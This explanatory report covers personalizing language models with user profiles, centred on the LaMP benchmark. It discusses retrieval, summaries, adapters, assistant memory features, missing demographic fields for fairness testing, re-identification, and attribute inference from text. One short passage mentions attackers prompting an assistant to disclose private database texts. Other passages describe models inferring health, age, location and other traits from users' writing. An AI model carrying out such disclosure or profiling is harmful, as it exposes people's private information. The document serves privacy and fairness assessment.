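# Personalizing language models with user profiles: assessing privacy and fairness when benchmarks lack demographic data

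## How a language model uses a person's writing history

Personalizing a language model means adapting its output to a particular person, so two people who send the same request may receive different answers. The adaptation is usually based on a record of what the person has written, rated or approved, such as reviews, emails, articles or chats with an assistant. Developers use personalization in search, shopping recommendations, writing tools and general-purpose assistants.

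Using a person's writing history creates two risks. It can reveal information about the person to the company that processes the history and to anyone who reads an answer that draws on it. A system may also reproduce some people's style or tastes better than others', and the difference may follow age, race or first language. Testing for this directly requires knowing which users belong to which group, but the most widely used test datasets do not record that. Both risks depend on which data reach the model, how they get there, and how much they improve the answer.

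Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, gave a definition that later work on the subject has largely kept. LaMP, short for Language Model Personalization, is a benchmark: a fixed set of tasks and data on which researchers compare methods. An ordinary language model takes an input $x$ and predicts an output $y$. A personalized one predicts $y$ from $x$ together with a user profile $P_u$, the stored data about user $u$:

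$$P_u = \{(x_{u1}, y_{u1}), (x_{u2}, y_{u2}), \ldots, (x_{um_u}, y_{um_u})\}$$

A user profile is a set of pairs, each made up of a past input and the output that the person produced or approved for it. A shopper's pair might be a product review and its star rating, and a researcher's might be a paper's abstract and its title. The texts in the profile that the person wrote are their writing history. The profile need not contain a name, an age or any other description of the person.

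### From request to prompt

The plainest way to use a profile is to paste all of it into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Profiles are often too long for that. The average product-review profile in LaMP holds about 188 reviews, and every extra word costs computing time. Salemi and colleagues therefore select a few items afresh for each request, which is known as retrieval-based personalization. A query function $\phi_q$ turns the request $x_i$ into a search query; in LaMP the query is simply the request's own text. A retriever $R$ scores the items in $P_u$ against the query and returns the best $k$ of them. A prompt function $\phi_p$ then writes those items and the request into a single text $\bar{x}_i$, which goes to the model:

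$$\bar{x}_i = \phi_p\big(x_i,\; R(\phi_q(x_i), P_u, k)\big)$$

The retriever can be simple. BM25, a long-established search formula, scores an item by the words it shares with the query. Contriever, a neural network, turns the query and the item into lists of numbers and compares them, so it can match texts that use different words for the same thing. A recency rule ignores the query and returns the newest items.

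Suppose a shopper writes that her new kettle boils fast but its lid broke within a week, and the model has to predict her rating from one to five stars. The query function passes her review on unchanged. With Contriever and $k = 4$, the settings that Salemi and colleagues chose for this task after tuning, the retriever returns the four earlier reviews closest in content, perhaps including one about a toaster with a loose lever. The prompt function writes each as the rating, the words "is the score for", and the review in quotation marks. It then joins the four with "and" and adds the new review at the end. LaMP allows 512 tokens, or word fragments, of input and reserves 256 for the request, which leaves (512 − 256)/4 = 64 tokens for each old review. A longer review loses some of its text but keeps its rating. If the shopper gave two stars to other goods that broke early, the prompt now contains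 evidence for a two-star rating, whereas the wording of the new review alone might suggest three.

Whoever runs the personalization service keeps the full profile in a database and sends the four selected reviews, largely word for word, to the provider, the organization that runs the model. A different request selects a different four, so a provider that keeps its prompts could assemble a good part of the profile over many requests. Salemi and colleagues saw no privacy concern in retrieval with an off-the-shelf model, provided that the model runs in-house or with a trusted third party, so an assessor needs to check whether it does.

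### Other ways to carry a profile

A service can replace a person's old texts with a written summary. A model reads the history once and writes a paragraph or two about the person's interests and habits, which the service stores and places at the start of each later prompt. In *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such summaries from the 15 most recent items in a person's history. The model is rewarded when a second model can use the summary to pick out that person's later texts from other people's, and again when the second model, given one of those texts, can pick out the right summary from a set. This reward favors summaries that single a person out, which helps personalization but is a problem for privacy. Each request also includes the full summary, and although it no longer includes the old texts, the model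 that wrote the summary had to read them.

A per-user adapter puts the profile into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Retraining a whole model for every person would cost too much, so developers freeze the shared model and train a small add-on for each person. A common technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$ by adding $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and $r$ is small. (Here $k$ is a matrix dimension, not the number of retrieved items.) For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 8$, the add-on has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

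An adapter trained on a person's writing history stores the personal data as weights, which nobody can read as text. Some developers present this as a privacy advantage, though whoever trains the adapter still needs the history. Salemi and colleagues were more wary of training on private data, because attackers have had some success in working out whether a given text was part of a model's training set.

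Adapters also have a practical drawback, because storage grows with the number of users. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a short learned vector sequence per person, which needs about 130 times fewer parameters per user than OPPU, a method that trains one adapter for each person. The system still stores a numerical encoding of every past record, so it keeps the person's history in another form. Developers also often combine adapters with retrieval or summaries, which puts personal text in the prompt. Neither adapters nor retrieval is more accurate on every task. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, OPPU adapters alone tagged 67.9% of films correctly, against 59.8% for the best retrieval setting, while retrieval did slightly better on scholarly titles.

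General-purpose assistants combine several of these methods in what the companies call memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a new version, which *Dreaming* describes as a background process that keeps a running synthesis of many conversations. Users can review a summary of this synthesis, although OpenAI notes that the summary may leave things out.

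Anthropic's assistant Claude saves notes by topic during a chat. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, this memory is on by default for individual users, paying or not, and subscribers can also have Claude search their old chats by retrieval, broadly the same method LaMP uses. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that Claude does not store health, race, ethnicity, religious belief, politics or gender identity unless the user opts in. This default protects people but also leaves out several attributes that a fairness test would need.

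Users can ask Google's Gemini assistant to save facts, such as that they do not own a car (*Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). A broader feature, Personal Intelligence, lets Gemini use past chats, instructions and data from connected apps, including Gmail, Google Photos, and search and YouTube history. In March 2026 Google offered it only to adult subscribers in the United States.

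All of these products keep personal data on the company's own systems, usually in more than one copy. Deleting a ChatGPT or Claude conversation may leave behind a separate memory or note that came from it. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to disconnect the app and delete the chats that mention it. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user opts out. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every place the data are stored and the deletion rule for each.

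A LaMP profile contains the person's own past texts and labels, whereas much of an assistant's memory is notes a model wrote about the person. LaMP scores are evidence about the general approach, but they don't measure how well any of these products works.

### LaMP's tasks and scores

LaMP has seven tasks. In three of them, the model chooses a label: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a user will give a film, or how many stars a shopper will give a product. In the other four, it writes a short text: a news headline, the title of a scholarly article, the subject line of an email, or a tweet reworded in the person's style. The data includes only people with a minimum number of past items on record.

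The score for the text tasks is ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words between the model's text and what the person actually wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives Salemi and colleagues' 2023 test results for FlanT5-base, a small model they trained on each task. The test users did not appear in the training data.

| Task | Measure | No profile | One random item from all users' profiles | One random item from the person's own profile | Selected items from the person's own profile |
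|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice | accuracy | 0.518 | 0.539 | 0.598 | 0.734 |
| Film tags | accuracy | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.556 |
| Star ratings | mean error (lower is better) | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.284 | 0.246 |
| News headlines | ROUGE-1 | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.186 |
| Scholarly titles | ROUGE-1 | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.450 |
| Email subjects | ROUGE-1 | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.587 |
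| Tweets | ROUGE-1 | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.528 |

Adding selected items from the profile improved results on every task, except that larger models not trained on the tasks did slightly worse on tweets. The gains were useful but modest for scholarly titles, where scores rose from 0.418 to 0.450, and for headlines, where they rose from 0.153 to 0.186. Across the benchmark, the average relative improvement was 23.5% for models trained on the tasks and 12.2% for the larger models.

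These figures come from models that are now far out of date. In 2026, Ju and colleagues ran six of the tasks with Qwen3-4B, a newer open model that they also trained on each task. Without a profile, it scored 0.160 on headlines and 0.441 on titles. It scored 0.210 and 0.498 with the person's 15 most recent texts in the prompt, and 0.199 and 0.494 with the best of the trained summaries. They scored later texts by known users on LaMP's development data, so their results are not directly comparable with those of 2023, but a profile clearly still helps.

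Raw history outperformed summaries on all the writing tasks in that experiment, while summaries did slightly better on citations and film tags. Ju and colleagues attribute this partly to ROUGE, which gives higher scores for shared wording. Old texts preserve a person's turns of phrase, and a summary removes them. An assessor who compares the two on ROUGE alone may therefore underrate summaries, which send less of the person's own text to the provider.

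### How much of the benefit is personal

The fourth column of the table shows a control in which Salemi and colleagues gave the model one item drawn at random from all users' profiles, which almost always belonged to someone else. On email subjects, this raised the score from 0.379 to 0.473. That gain of 0.094 is 45% of the full 0.208 gained with emails selected from the person's own profile. Drawing the random email from the person's own profile added only another 0.013. Most of the remaining gain came from relevance, since a single email chosen by BM25 from the person's own profile scored 0.586.

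Emails are the extreme case. On scholarly titles, the random item lowered the score from 0.418 to 0.408, and it also worsened results on film tags and star ratings. The control's effect also depends on how the researchers divide the data. When they tested on later emails by users already in the training data, the random item accounted for 0.021 of the 0.068 improvement, less than a third.

A random item usually has nothing to do with the request, however, so a fairer comparison is another person's text on the same subject. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, made this comparison on six LaMP tasks, leaving out the email task. Relevant items from other people improved results for film tags and scholarly titles but worsened them on the other four tasks. Relevant items from the person's own profile helped in almost every case. They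 took this as evidence that profiles work mainly because they are personal. But their retriever searched a random pool of other people's items no larger than an average profile, so even the best match may not have been very relevant.

*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used stricter matching. For each record in a prompt, the researchers looked for another user's record with similar content, length and relevance to the request, and found one in 87.5% of cases. They then measured how much each profile raised the probability the model gave to the correct answer, compared with no profile. The person's own records raised the log probability by 0.041 per token. The matched strangers' records raised it by 0.024, nearly three fifths as much, and random records from other users by 0.012. The newer model and different measure may explain part of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues,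 but the closer matching probably matters too.

So part of the apparent benefit is often generic, and how much is generic depends on the task and on how good a substitute the tester finds. A developer could get the generic part from an invented example or a volunteer's text, without sending anything about the user. Only the benefit that the user's own records add beyond a well-matched substitute can justify exposing those records. A test that compares a full profile with an empty one overstates this added benefit whenever the substitute would also have helped.

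Wu and colleagues also tested which half of each input-output pair matters more, by combining inputs from one set of records with outputs from another. The outputs mattered more. For film tags, headlines and titles, the model did about as well or better when the prompt contained only the person's past outputs, without the texts they belonged to. Star ratings were the exception, since a "2" means little without its review. On this evidence, a service that generates headlines could leave the old articles out of its prompts, though it would still be sending headlines the person wrote.

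### Gains, groups and averages

Personalization gain is the score with the user profile minus the score without it, for the same person and the same request. For error measures, where lower is better, it is the score without the profile minus the score with it. LaMP's gain of 0.032 on scholarly titles is an average over 2,500 test cases, and very different distributions could produce that average. Everyone might gain 0.032, or four fifths of the users might gain 0.045 while the remaining fifth lose 0.020.

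Real results vary in this way. Liu and colleagues found that when every prompt included five retrieved records, 23.2% of cases came out worse than with no profile. With ten records the share rose to 31.7%, even though overall quality fell by less than one point on their 100-point index. Salemi and colleagues' star-rating results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, show a similar pattern. The profile cut the mean error from 0.706 to 0.620, but some predictions became considerably worse, which raised the root-mean-square error, a measure that weighs large mistakes more heavily, from 0.972 to 1.049.

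Figures like these show that some requests score worse with a profile, but not which groups of users they come from. Identifying the groups requires a demographic field, a recorded attribute such as age, gender, race or first language attached to each user in the dataset. An assessor can then compute a group gap, which is the difference between two groups in average score, error rate or personalization gain. These gaps can differ, so it is useful to compute more than one. If a profile lifts one group from 0.50 to 0.53 and another from 0.40 to 0.43, the gap in gain is zero but the gap in score is still 0.10. LaMP as it stands doesn't allow these calculations, because each entry consists of an input, a target output and a profile, with no demographic field.

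## What the benchmark datasets record about their users

Salemi and colleagues built LaMP from existing collections of text, without recruiting anyone. They sorted the texts by author and treated each author's texts as a profile. What an assessor can learn about LaMP's users therefore depends on what those collections contained and how much of it the researchers kept.

One version of the benchmark tests a model on people absent from the training data, and the other tests it on later texts by people included in that data. In *ClusterRAG*, Nkhata, Oyshi and colleagues (2026) counted the users in the second version for every task except email, and the table gives these counts.

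| Task | Source | One profile item | Who qualifies | Users | Demographic fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice | Citation Network Dataset, version 14 | title and abstract of a paper | authors of at least 50 papers in English, each with an abstract and a reference list | 6,542 | none |
| Film tags | MovieLens tags, with plot summaries from The Movie Database | plot summary and tag | people with at least five tagged films, one tag per film, from the 15 most common tags | 929 | none, though early MovieLens releases had them |
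| Star ratings | Amazon reviews | review and stars | a random sample of people with at least 100 reviews, minus the most active 1% | 20,000 | none |
| News headlines | HuffPost articles | article and headline | first-named authors of at least 10 articles (4 in the version with new people) | 1,643 | none |
| Scholarly titles | Citation Network Dataset, version 14 | abstract and title | same rule as for citation choice | 14,682 | none |
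| Email subjects | Avocado email collection | email and subject line | senders of 10 to 200 emails, counting only emails of 30 words or more with subjects of five words or more | no count | none |
| Tweets | Sentiment140 | tweet | people with at least 10 tweets of 10 words or more | 13,437 | none |

At least one of these sources once had demographic fields. GroupLens, the University of Minnesota research group behind the film site MovieLens, listed each user's age, gender, occupation and ZIP code in its early releases of 100,000 and one million ratings. The larger releases that followed added tags but identify users only by number. The citation data and the HuffPost articles have never had demographic fields, but they include author names. Salemi and colleagues grouped the texts by author and then kept only the texts.

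*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to longer writing: whole emails, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Three of the four sources are the same as LaMP's, and the fourth is a collection of Reddit posts that end with the author's short summary. Reviews in LongLaMP profiles have more context than those in LaMP because they include the reviewer's summary and a description of the product. The paper's definition of a profile allows fixed facts about a person, but the profiles in its four tasks contain only past texts and the details attached to them, so LongLaMP has no demographic fields either.

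The benchmark's chronological version sets aside a person's last three texts for training and testing and uses the earlier ones as the profile, so a person needs at least four texts to have a profile. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) groups the released data by user and counts 22,721 authors of abstracts, 16,097 reviewers and 16,236 Reddit users.

LaMP-QA, a 2025 benchmark from two of LaMP's creators, uses questions posted on Stack Exchange sites. Each person's profile consists of their earlier questions. Answers are scored on whether they cover the points the asker raised when explaining the question, so the benchmark can only use questions from people who wrote such explanations. LaMP-QA also lacks demographic fields, but Stack Exchange's public data files include an optional location and self-description for each account, and older files included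 an optional age.

### Who the selection rules leave out

Researchers set minimum history lengths because a retriever needs something to choose from. But most people who shop online never write 100 reviews, and a minimum of 50 papers excludes nearly all doctoral students, along with established researchers in fields where people publish less. Language narrows the population further. Salemi and colleagues state an English-only rule just for the scholarly papers, but Nkhata and colleagues describe the whole benchmark as English text. Someone who writes mainly in Spanish is either missing or represented only by what they wrote in English.

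The version of LaMP that tests on new people doesn't fill this gap. Kumar and colleagues say that LongLaMP's equivalent recreates a "cold start", in which a system serves someone it knows nothing about. But the new people in its abstract-writing task, though absent from the model's training data, come with an average of 120 past papers each and are among the most prolific writers in their field.

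These omissions affect a fairness test even if someone later adds demographic fields. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of group $g$ that passes the selection rule. The group's average personalization gain is then

$$\bar{G}_g = \pi_g\,\bar{G}_g^{\text{in}} + (1-\pi_g)\,\bar{G}_g^{\text{out}}$$

where $\bar{G}_g^{\text{in}}$ is the average among people who pass and $\bar{G}_g^{\text{out}}$ the average among those who don't. The benchmark measures only $\bar{G}_g^{\text{in}}$. Suppose 20% of one group's reviewers and 5% of another's have written 100 reviews. A test might find equal gains in the two groups, but for the second group that result would describe one reviewer in twenty.

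It is unclear how much light users lose by having short histories. Sui and colleagues tested this with LINEUP, a method that adjusts eight numbers for each user on top of a shared model. On news headlines, LINEUP scored nearly as well with only a person's earliest article as with the full history, and the scores of several rival methods also changed little as the history grew. That suggests a short history may be enough for some tasks. But the people in the experiment were prolific journalists whose histories the researchers had cut short, and occasional writers may differ from them in more than the number of articles.

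Later studies often narrow the population again by testing on the people with the longest histories. The 101 reviewers in Sui and colleagues' rating test have an average of 960 past reviews, compared with about 185 for everyone in the task. The 101 authors in their scholarly-title test average 443 papers, compared with 88. The rating test also has only 112 requests, roughly one per person, far too few to tell whether the model serves any particular reviewer badly. Dividing 101 people by age or first language would leave very small groups.

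Researchers sometimes also exclude people because of how they rate. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) ranked LaMP's reviewers by number of reviews and took the top 100, but skipped nine who gave the same score in more than 90% of their reviews. All nine gave five stars at least 92% of the time. Excluding them makes sense for studying personalization, since a model can predict such a reviewer's scores without knowing much about them, but someone assessing fairness would still want to know who they are.

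### When many entries belong to one person

One person can have several entries in LaMP. In the film, headline and email tasks of the version with new people, Salemi and colleagues turned each of a person's items into a request, used that person's other items as the profile, and kept a random half of the resulting entries. Two entries from the same person in the film task, for example, therefore have almost identical profiles.

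Some later researchers treated each entry as a separate user. Chen and colleagues instead merged film-tagging entries that shared more than half of their past items, which left 50 users. They were testing Heirloom, a system that moves a phone's per-user adapter to a new model, and used the 20 users with the most films. One user had 3,190 films, or 56% of all test items, and the other 19 had between 92 and 251 each.

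Such an imbalance makes the choice of average important. If user $u$ has $n_u$ test items and an average score of $s_u$, and there are $U$ users, the two common averages are

$$\bar{s}_{\text{item}} = \frac{\sum_u n_u s_u}{\sum_u n_u} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{s}_{\text{user}} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_u s_u$$

Averaging accuracy per item gives the heaviest tagger more weight than the other 19 people combined, while averaging per user gives that person one twentieth of the weight. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 51.2% for the heaviest tagger and an average of 58.9% for the rest. Its overall accuracy is therefore 58.5% when averaged per user but about 54.6% when averaged per item, assuming a rate of 58.9% across all the other users' films.

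The heaviest tagger would distort a group comparison more. If an assessor split the 20 people into two groups of ten, this person would account for nearly three quarters of the films in one group, so an average per film would mostly reflect one person's habits. Those habits are also distinctive, since a model that always answered with one particular tag would be right on 37% of this person's films.

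Chen and colleagues averaged per user and left the heaviest tagger out of their main results. Adding that person back changed their main comparison by at most 0.1 percentage points, so their conclusions don't depend on the exclusion. Studies that treat each entry as a separate person may also put the same person in both the training and the test data, even though they report results for new users.

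The figure of 50 users may be too low. Nkhata and colleagues and Sui and colleagues both count 929 users in the chronological version of the task. Part of the difference may come from using different versions, but the merging rule could also have joined different people. The film summaries come from a shared database, so two fans who tagged the same popular films could look like one person. When Chen and colleagues applied the rule to product ratings, all 22,500 entries remained separate users. That is reassuring about the ratings, but it is a weak test of whether the rule merges different people, because two shoppers rarely write the same review.

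A dataset may also make the opposite error and count several people as one. The 101 authors in Sui and colleagues' test of abstract writing have an average of 1,291 past papers. A few scientists do have that many, but some of these authors may be several researchers who share a name. This mistake is especially likely with common Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, so it would affect some groups more than others.

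Published statistics don't always match the data. Kumar and colleagues report that Reddit profiles in LongLaMP average 50 posts, with a standard deviation of 2,899. Only a few enormous profiles could produce that spread. One possible cause is that Reddit shows the same placeholder name for every deleted account, which would pool many people's posts into one profile. Yet in the data that Sui and colleagues used, the 100 longest Reddit histories average only 261 posts. LaMP's ratings data has a smaller mismatch. Chen and colleagues found 125 reviewers with fewer than 60 reviews, although the stated minimum is 100. An assessor should therefore count the users and measure profile sizes in the copy being tested, and report the average per user.

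### Whether the profiles are anonymous

Nkhata and colleagues write that LaMP's documents "do not contain personally identifiable information" that could compromise privacy, and elsewhere describe the profiles as anonymized. This matters because their method, ClusterRAG, finds people with similar histories and can put one person's texts in the prompt for another.

For several LaMP tasks, the texts in a user's profile can reveal the user's name, even though the profile has no name field. A researcher's profile, for example, consists of the titles and abstracts of dozens of published papers. A web search for one title finds the paper and its list of perhaps five authors. A search for a second title finds another list, and usually only one or two names appear on both. Searching for a few more titles leaves one name, and the whole process takes minutes and no special skill.

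News writers are easier still to identify, since HuffPost prints their names with their articles. Amazon shows reviews under a display name, which may be invented but connects the review to everything else on the account. Tweets are harder to trace with certainty. Those in Sentiment140 date from 2009, and many have since disappeared, but searching for a surviving tweet's exact words can find the account, and some tweets mention other people by username. The film tags come closest to supporting the claim. Each profile contains plot summaries that someone else wrote, with one of 15 tags for each, so identifying the person would probably require knowing from another source what they had watched.

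Salemi and colleagues describe most of LaMP's data as publicly available on the web. In defense of Nkhata and colleagues, research on public texts reveals little that strangers could not already read. Public availability may limit harm, but it doesn't make the profiles anonymous. Under EU data protection law, a record is personal data if someone could, with reasonable effort, identify the person by combining it with other information. The defense also doesn't apply to the private messages and notes that a real assistant stores.

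The texts are public, and Salemi and colleagues warn that language models may have seen some of them in training. If a model given a researcher's abstracts correctly names the author, it may have inferred the name from the profile or memorized the papers. These are hard to distinguish in a privacy test on LaMP, so such a test may overstate how much a model could learn from a stranger's unpublished writing.

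Nkhata and colleagues warn that drawing on similar users may amplify existing biases if some groups are overrepresented in the data. They recommend testing for bias, but LaMP has no field they could use to check whether any group is overrepresented.

### The Avocado emails

One LaMP source, the Avocado Research Email Collection, is private. It contains emails and attachments from 279 accounts at a now-closed information technology company, given the pseudonym "Avocado". The Linguistic Data Consortium, a US organization that licenses language data to researchers, distributes the collection to institutions that sign a usage agreement.

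Salemi and colleagues chose these emails partly because the restrictions make it unlikely that a language model saw the messages in training. Both benchmark papers report results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on their other tasks but not on email, probably because the agreement does not let researchers send the messages to an outside company. Kumar and colleagues wrote an artificial email to illustrate their task, to keep the real ones confidential.

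Many later studies leave out the email data. Nkhata and colleagues do so because the data are not public. Sui and colleagues cite privacy concerns for omitting the email task from LaMP and the need for a license for omitting it from LongLaMP. These reasons are understandable, but as a result most research on these benchmarks now covers only writing that people chose to publish. Researchers test email least, although it is the closest of these data to what a personal assistant handles and was the writing task on which a profile helped most in LaMP's original results.

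Including the emails would not broaden the user population much, because they come from one company's correspondence and the rule of 10 to 200 emails per user excludes the people who sent the fewest and the most. Salemi and colleagues grouped messages by the sender's address, so the users may include clients or friends who wrote to the staff and had no part in any decision to release the collection.

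### Why a demographic field is missing

A missing field may mean that nobody collected the information, that someone removed it, or that an organization holds it but has not released it. An assessor has different options in each case, and benchmark papers seldom state which case applies.

A dataset's owner cannot supply demographic information that nobody collected. Each tweet in Sentiment140, for example, has an account name and a time, but nobody asked the users about their race or first language. An assessor can choose another dataset whose creators did ask, recruit people and ask them, or estimate group membership and accept the resulting errors. The same problem arises with a product that avoids storing such facts, as Claude's memory does by default with race and gender identity.

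If someone removed a demographic field from a dataset, an earlier copy may still have it. The early MovieLens releases record gender and age, so an assessor can use them to test whether a model predicts film ratings equally well for men and women, or for younger and older people. But those releases contain no tags, so they can't supply the missing fields for LaMP's tagging task. They also describe people who used the site around 2000. It is hard to tell from the files alone whether GroupLens removed the information from later releases or had stopped asking for it, so an assessor would have to ask the group.

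An organization that holds the demographic information can run the comparison itself. The assessor specifies the groups, the score and the averaging method, and the organization returns each group's average and size without sharing individual records. The assessor then has to trust the calculation or arrange for an auditor to repeat it. Google, for example, offers its Personal Intelligence feature only to adults, so it presumably has at least an estimate of each user's age. The company behind the Avocado emails presumably kept personnel records with its employees' ages, but it closed years ago, and there may be nobody left to run the comparison.

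## What a writing history reveals to whoever receives it

Most personalization benchmarks have no demographic fields, but anyone who reads a user's texts can often work out the user's age, sex or country, even if the user never stated it. Researchers call this attribute inference. Given enough text, a reader may also be able to identify the user. The danger depends on who the reader is and what else they know, so a privacy assessment starts with a threat model, which lists the people and organizations that could misuse the data and what each of them can see.

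### Who can see the profile

Take an assistant that uses retrieval-based personalization and rents its language model from another company. Many parties may see some of a user's data.

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The company that runs the assistant | the full user profile, every request and every answer |
| The provider of the model | each request, the profile items selected for it and the answer; over time, perhaps most of the profile |
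| Staff and contractors of either company | any stored logs and databases they have permission to open |
| Connected tools, such as a calendar or a shop | whatever the assistant sends when it uses them |
| Other users | answers that draw on someone else's texts, or a shared account's history |
| Outside observers | answers and recommendations they happen to see, plus anything the person has published |
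| Later recipients of the logs, such as researchers, courts and advertisers | stored conversations, often with the names removed |

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) also considers attackers who take data without permission. An attacker can write a prompt that tricks an assistant into disclosing texts from its private database, or study indirect signals from the system, known as side channels.

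Models can also leak their training data. In careful tests, attackers who try to tell whether a large model's original training included a given text do no better than guessing. They do much better against models fine-tuned on a small dataset, because fine-tuning usually repeats the same texts several times. A per-user adapter is an extreme case, since its training data comes from one person. Anyone who obtains the adapter may be able to check whether that person wrote a particular text.

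### Four ways the information gets out

*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) distinguishes four channels through which personalized systems leak private information, and illustrates them with a medical event in a user's calendar. Suppose the event is a weekly hospital appointment, and the user asks her assistant where to have lunch.

Data-access leakage happens when the system retrieves or sends private information that the task doesn't need. The assistant might include a user's hospital appointment in its prompt, so the provider receives it even if the answer only names a café. A tester who reads only the answers would miss this. Inferential leakage happens when the system works out something sensitive. From hospital appointments and an earlier question about nausea, the assistant might conclude that the user is being treated for cancer and save that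 as a note.

Behavioral leakage happens when other people can learn something about the user from what the system does. If the assistant starts recommending bland food and headscarves, a colleague who sees the user's screen may guess that the user is having chemotherapy. Compositional leakage comes from combining pieces of information that reveal little separately. One headscarf recommendation reveals almost nothing, but a colleague who sees several and knows that the user is away every Thursday morning can make the same guess.

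A single fact can pass through all four channels. Personalization depends on retrieval and inference, so not every instance of either is a privacy violation. Salha-Galvan and Xu ask whether the system needs the information for the task and whether the user would reasonably expect it to be used that way. Their test resembles contextual integrity, the view that privacy is violated when information flows against the norms of the setting in which it was shared. They want every audit to state which data the system may access or infer, for what purpose, and who may receive them.

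*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found signs of the first two channels in ChatGPT's memory. The study used an open model to classify 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. More than 95% of memory entries followed a message in which the user had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything. The memory also tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits, so a user who once asked about forgetfulness might end up with a permanent note about a cognitive problem.

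The 95% figure doesn't mean these users had refused permission. Zaman and Hoque searched the preceding message for phrases such as "remember this", and some users may have known about the memory setting and been happy with it. The conversations also end in February 2026, before OpenAI introduced its newer memory system, which probably relies even less on explicit requests.

### Whether the provider counts as trusted

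Researchers disagree about whether to treat the provider as a threat. In 2023, Salemi and colleagues accepted retrieval with an off-the-shelf model as long as its host was trusted. That assumption excludes the profile's main recipient from the threat model, and their paper didn't examine whether real providers deserve the trust.

LaMP's first author has since taken a different starting point. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi, 2026), written with LaMP co-author Hamed Zamani, treats a model run by a third party as "untrusted from a privacy perspective". On this view, the user doesn't want the provider to see the profile at all, so the harm occurs when the provider receives it, even if the provider never passes it on.

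The two positions are compatible, since the first applies only where the host is trusted, but in practice they lead to different assessments of the same product. The 2023 assumption suits a company that runs a model on its own servers to help employees with email the company already stores. It is much harder to defend for a consumer assistant that sends profiles to an outside provider, because trusting the provider also means trusting its staff, security and retention rules, and whatever a court or a future owner may require. Salemi and colleagues sent profiles to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in their experiments, but most of those texts were already public.

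The 2026 paper also tested how much a curious provider could learn. For 200 questions from the LaMP-QA benchmark, a model picked out one attribute, such as occupation, religion or location, from the asker's past posts and listed plausible alternatives. The same model, acting as the attacker, then had to choose the right value from five options, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. It was right every time when given the profile items, and 55% of the time when given only the question and a non-personalized answer.

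The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the attribute came from the same texts that the attacker could read. The 55% is more informative, because it means that withholding the profile protects a user only partly. The attacker can often infer the attribute from the question alone. Salemi also describes a method that keeps the profile on the user's device, which raised the attacker's accuracy only to 58.5%.

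A service might try to satisfy both sides by sending the provider a disguised profile, such as a paraphrased or encoded one. Salemi gives two reasons why this may fail. First, attackers can sometimes reconstruct the original profile from the disguised one. Second, if the disguised profile still works for personalization, the provider can use it to answer its own questions. It could ask for the user's ideal church, newspaper or neighborhood and learn from the answers without the user knowing. The same argument applies to a per-user adapter or a learned vector stored with the provider.

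### Working out characteristics from ordinary text

Computer scientists have guessed people's age and gender from their writing for decades, but they usually had to train a separate model for each attribute. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that a general-purpose language model could do it with a prompt. They collected comments from 520 Reddit users and asked GPT-4 to infer eight attributes, including location, income and relationship status. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. For example, it inferred that one user lived in Melbourne from a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a maneuver common there.

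The researchers in that experiment inferred users' attributes from their comments, because the users hadn't reported them, and kept only the labels they were fairly sure of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with their labels for users whose posts contained usable clues. It doesn't measure how many Reddit users could be profiled this way.

Later systems produce much fuller profiles. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, used a group of cooperating models to analyze the activity of 250 Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. The system inferred about 86 attributes per person, including health conditions and relationships, and was about 50 times cheaper and 120 times faster than human profilers. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 inferences and agreed with all those in which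 the system had high confidence. However, they could only check the inferences against the posts, because they had no way to learn the truth about the users.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) is one of two 2026 studies that compare inferences with what people said about themselves. It used 208 Reddit users who had put their age and sex in the label beside their username. After comments that stated either one directly were deleted, the system inferred age correctly for 80.8% of users and sex for 88.5%. Random guessing would get sex right half the time. The system was designed to show which posts led to each inference, which made it somewhat less accurate. For the 143 users whose histories every tested method could process, putting the whole history in one prompt was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for GraphProfiler.

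Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used private ChatGPT histories, which are closer to what an assistant stores. The histories came from the same 1,057 donors, who had reported their age, gender and country in a survey. After removing messages in which people described themselves, the researchers asked Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, to infer all three. They scored it with weighted F1, which combines the share of the model's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it identifies, then averages across groups, weighted by size. A perfect score is 1.

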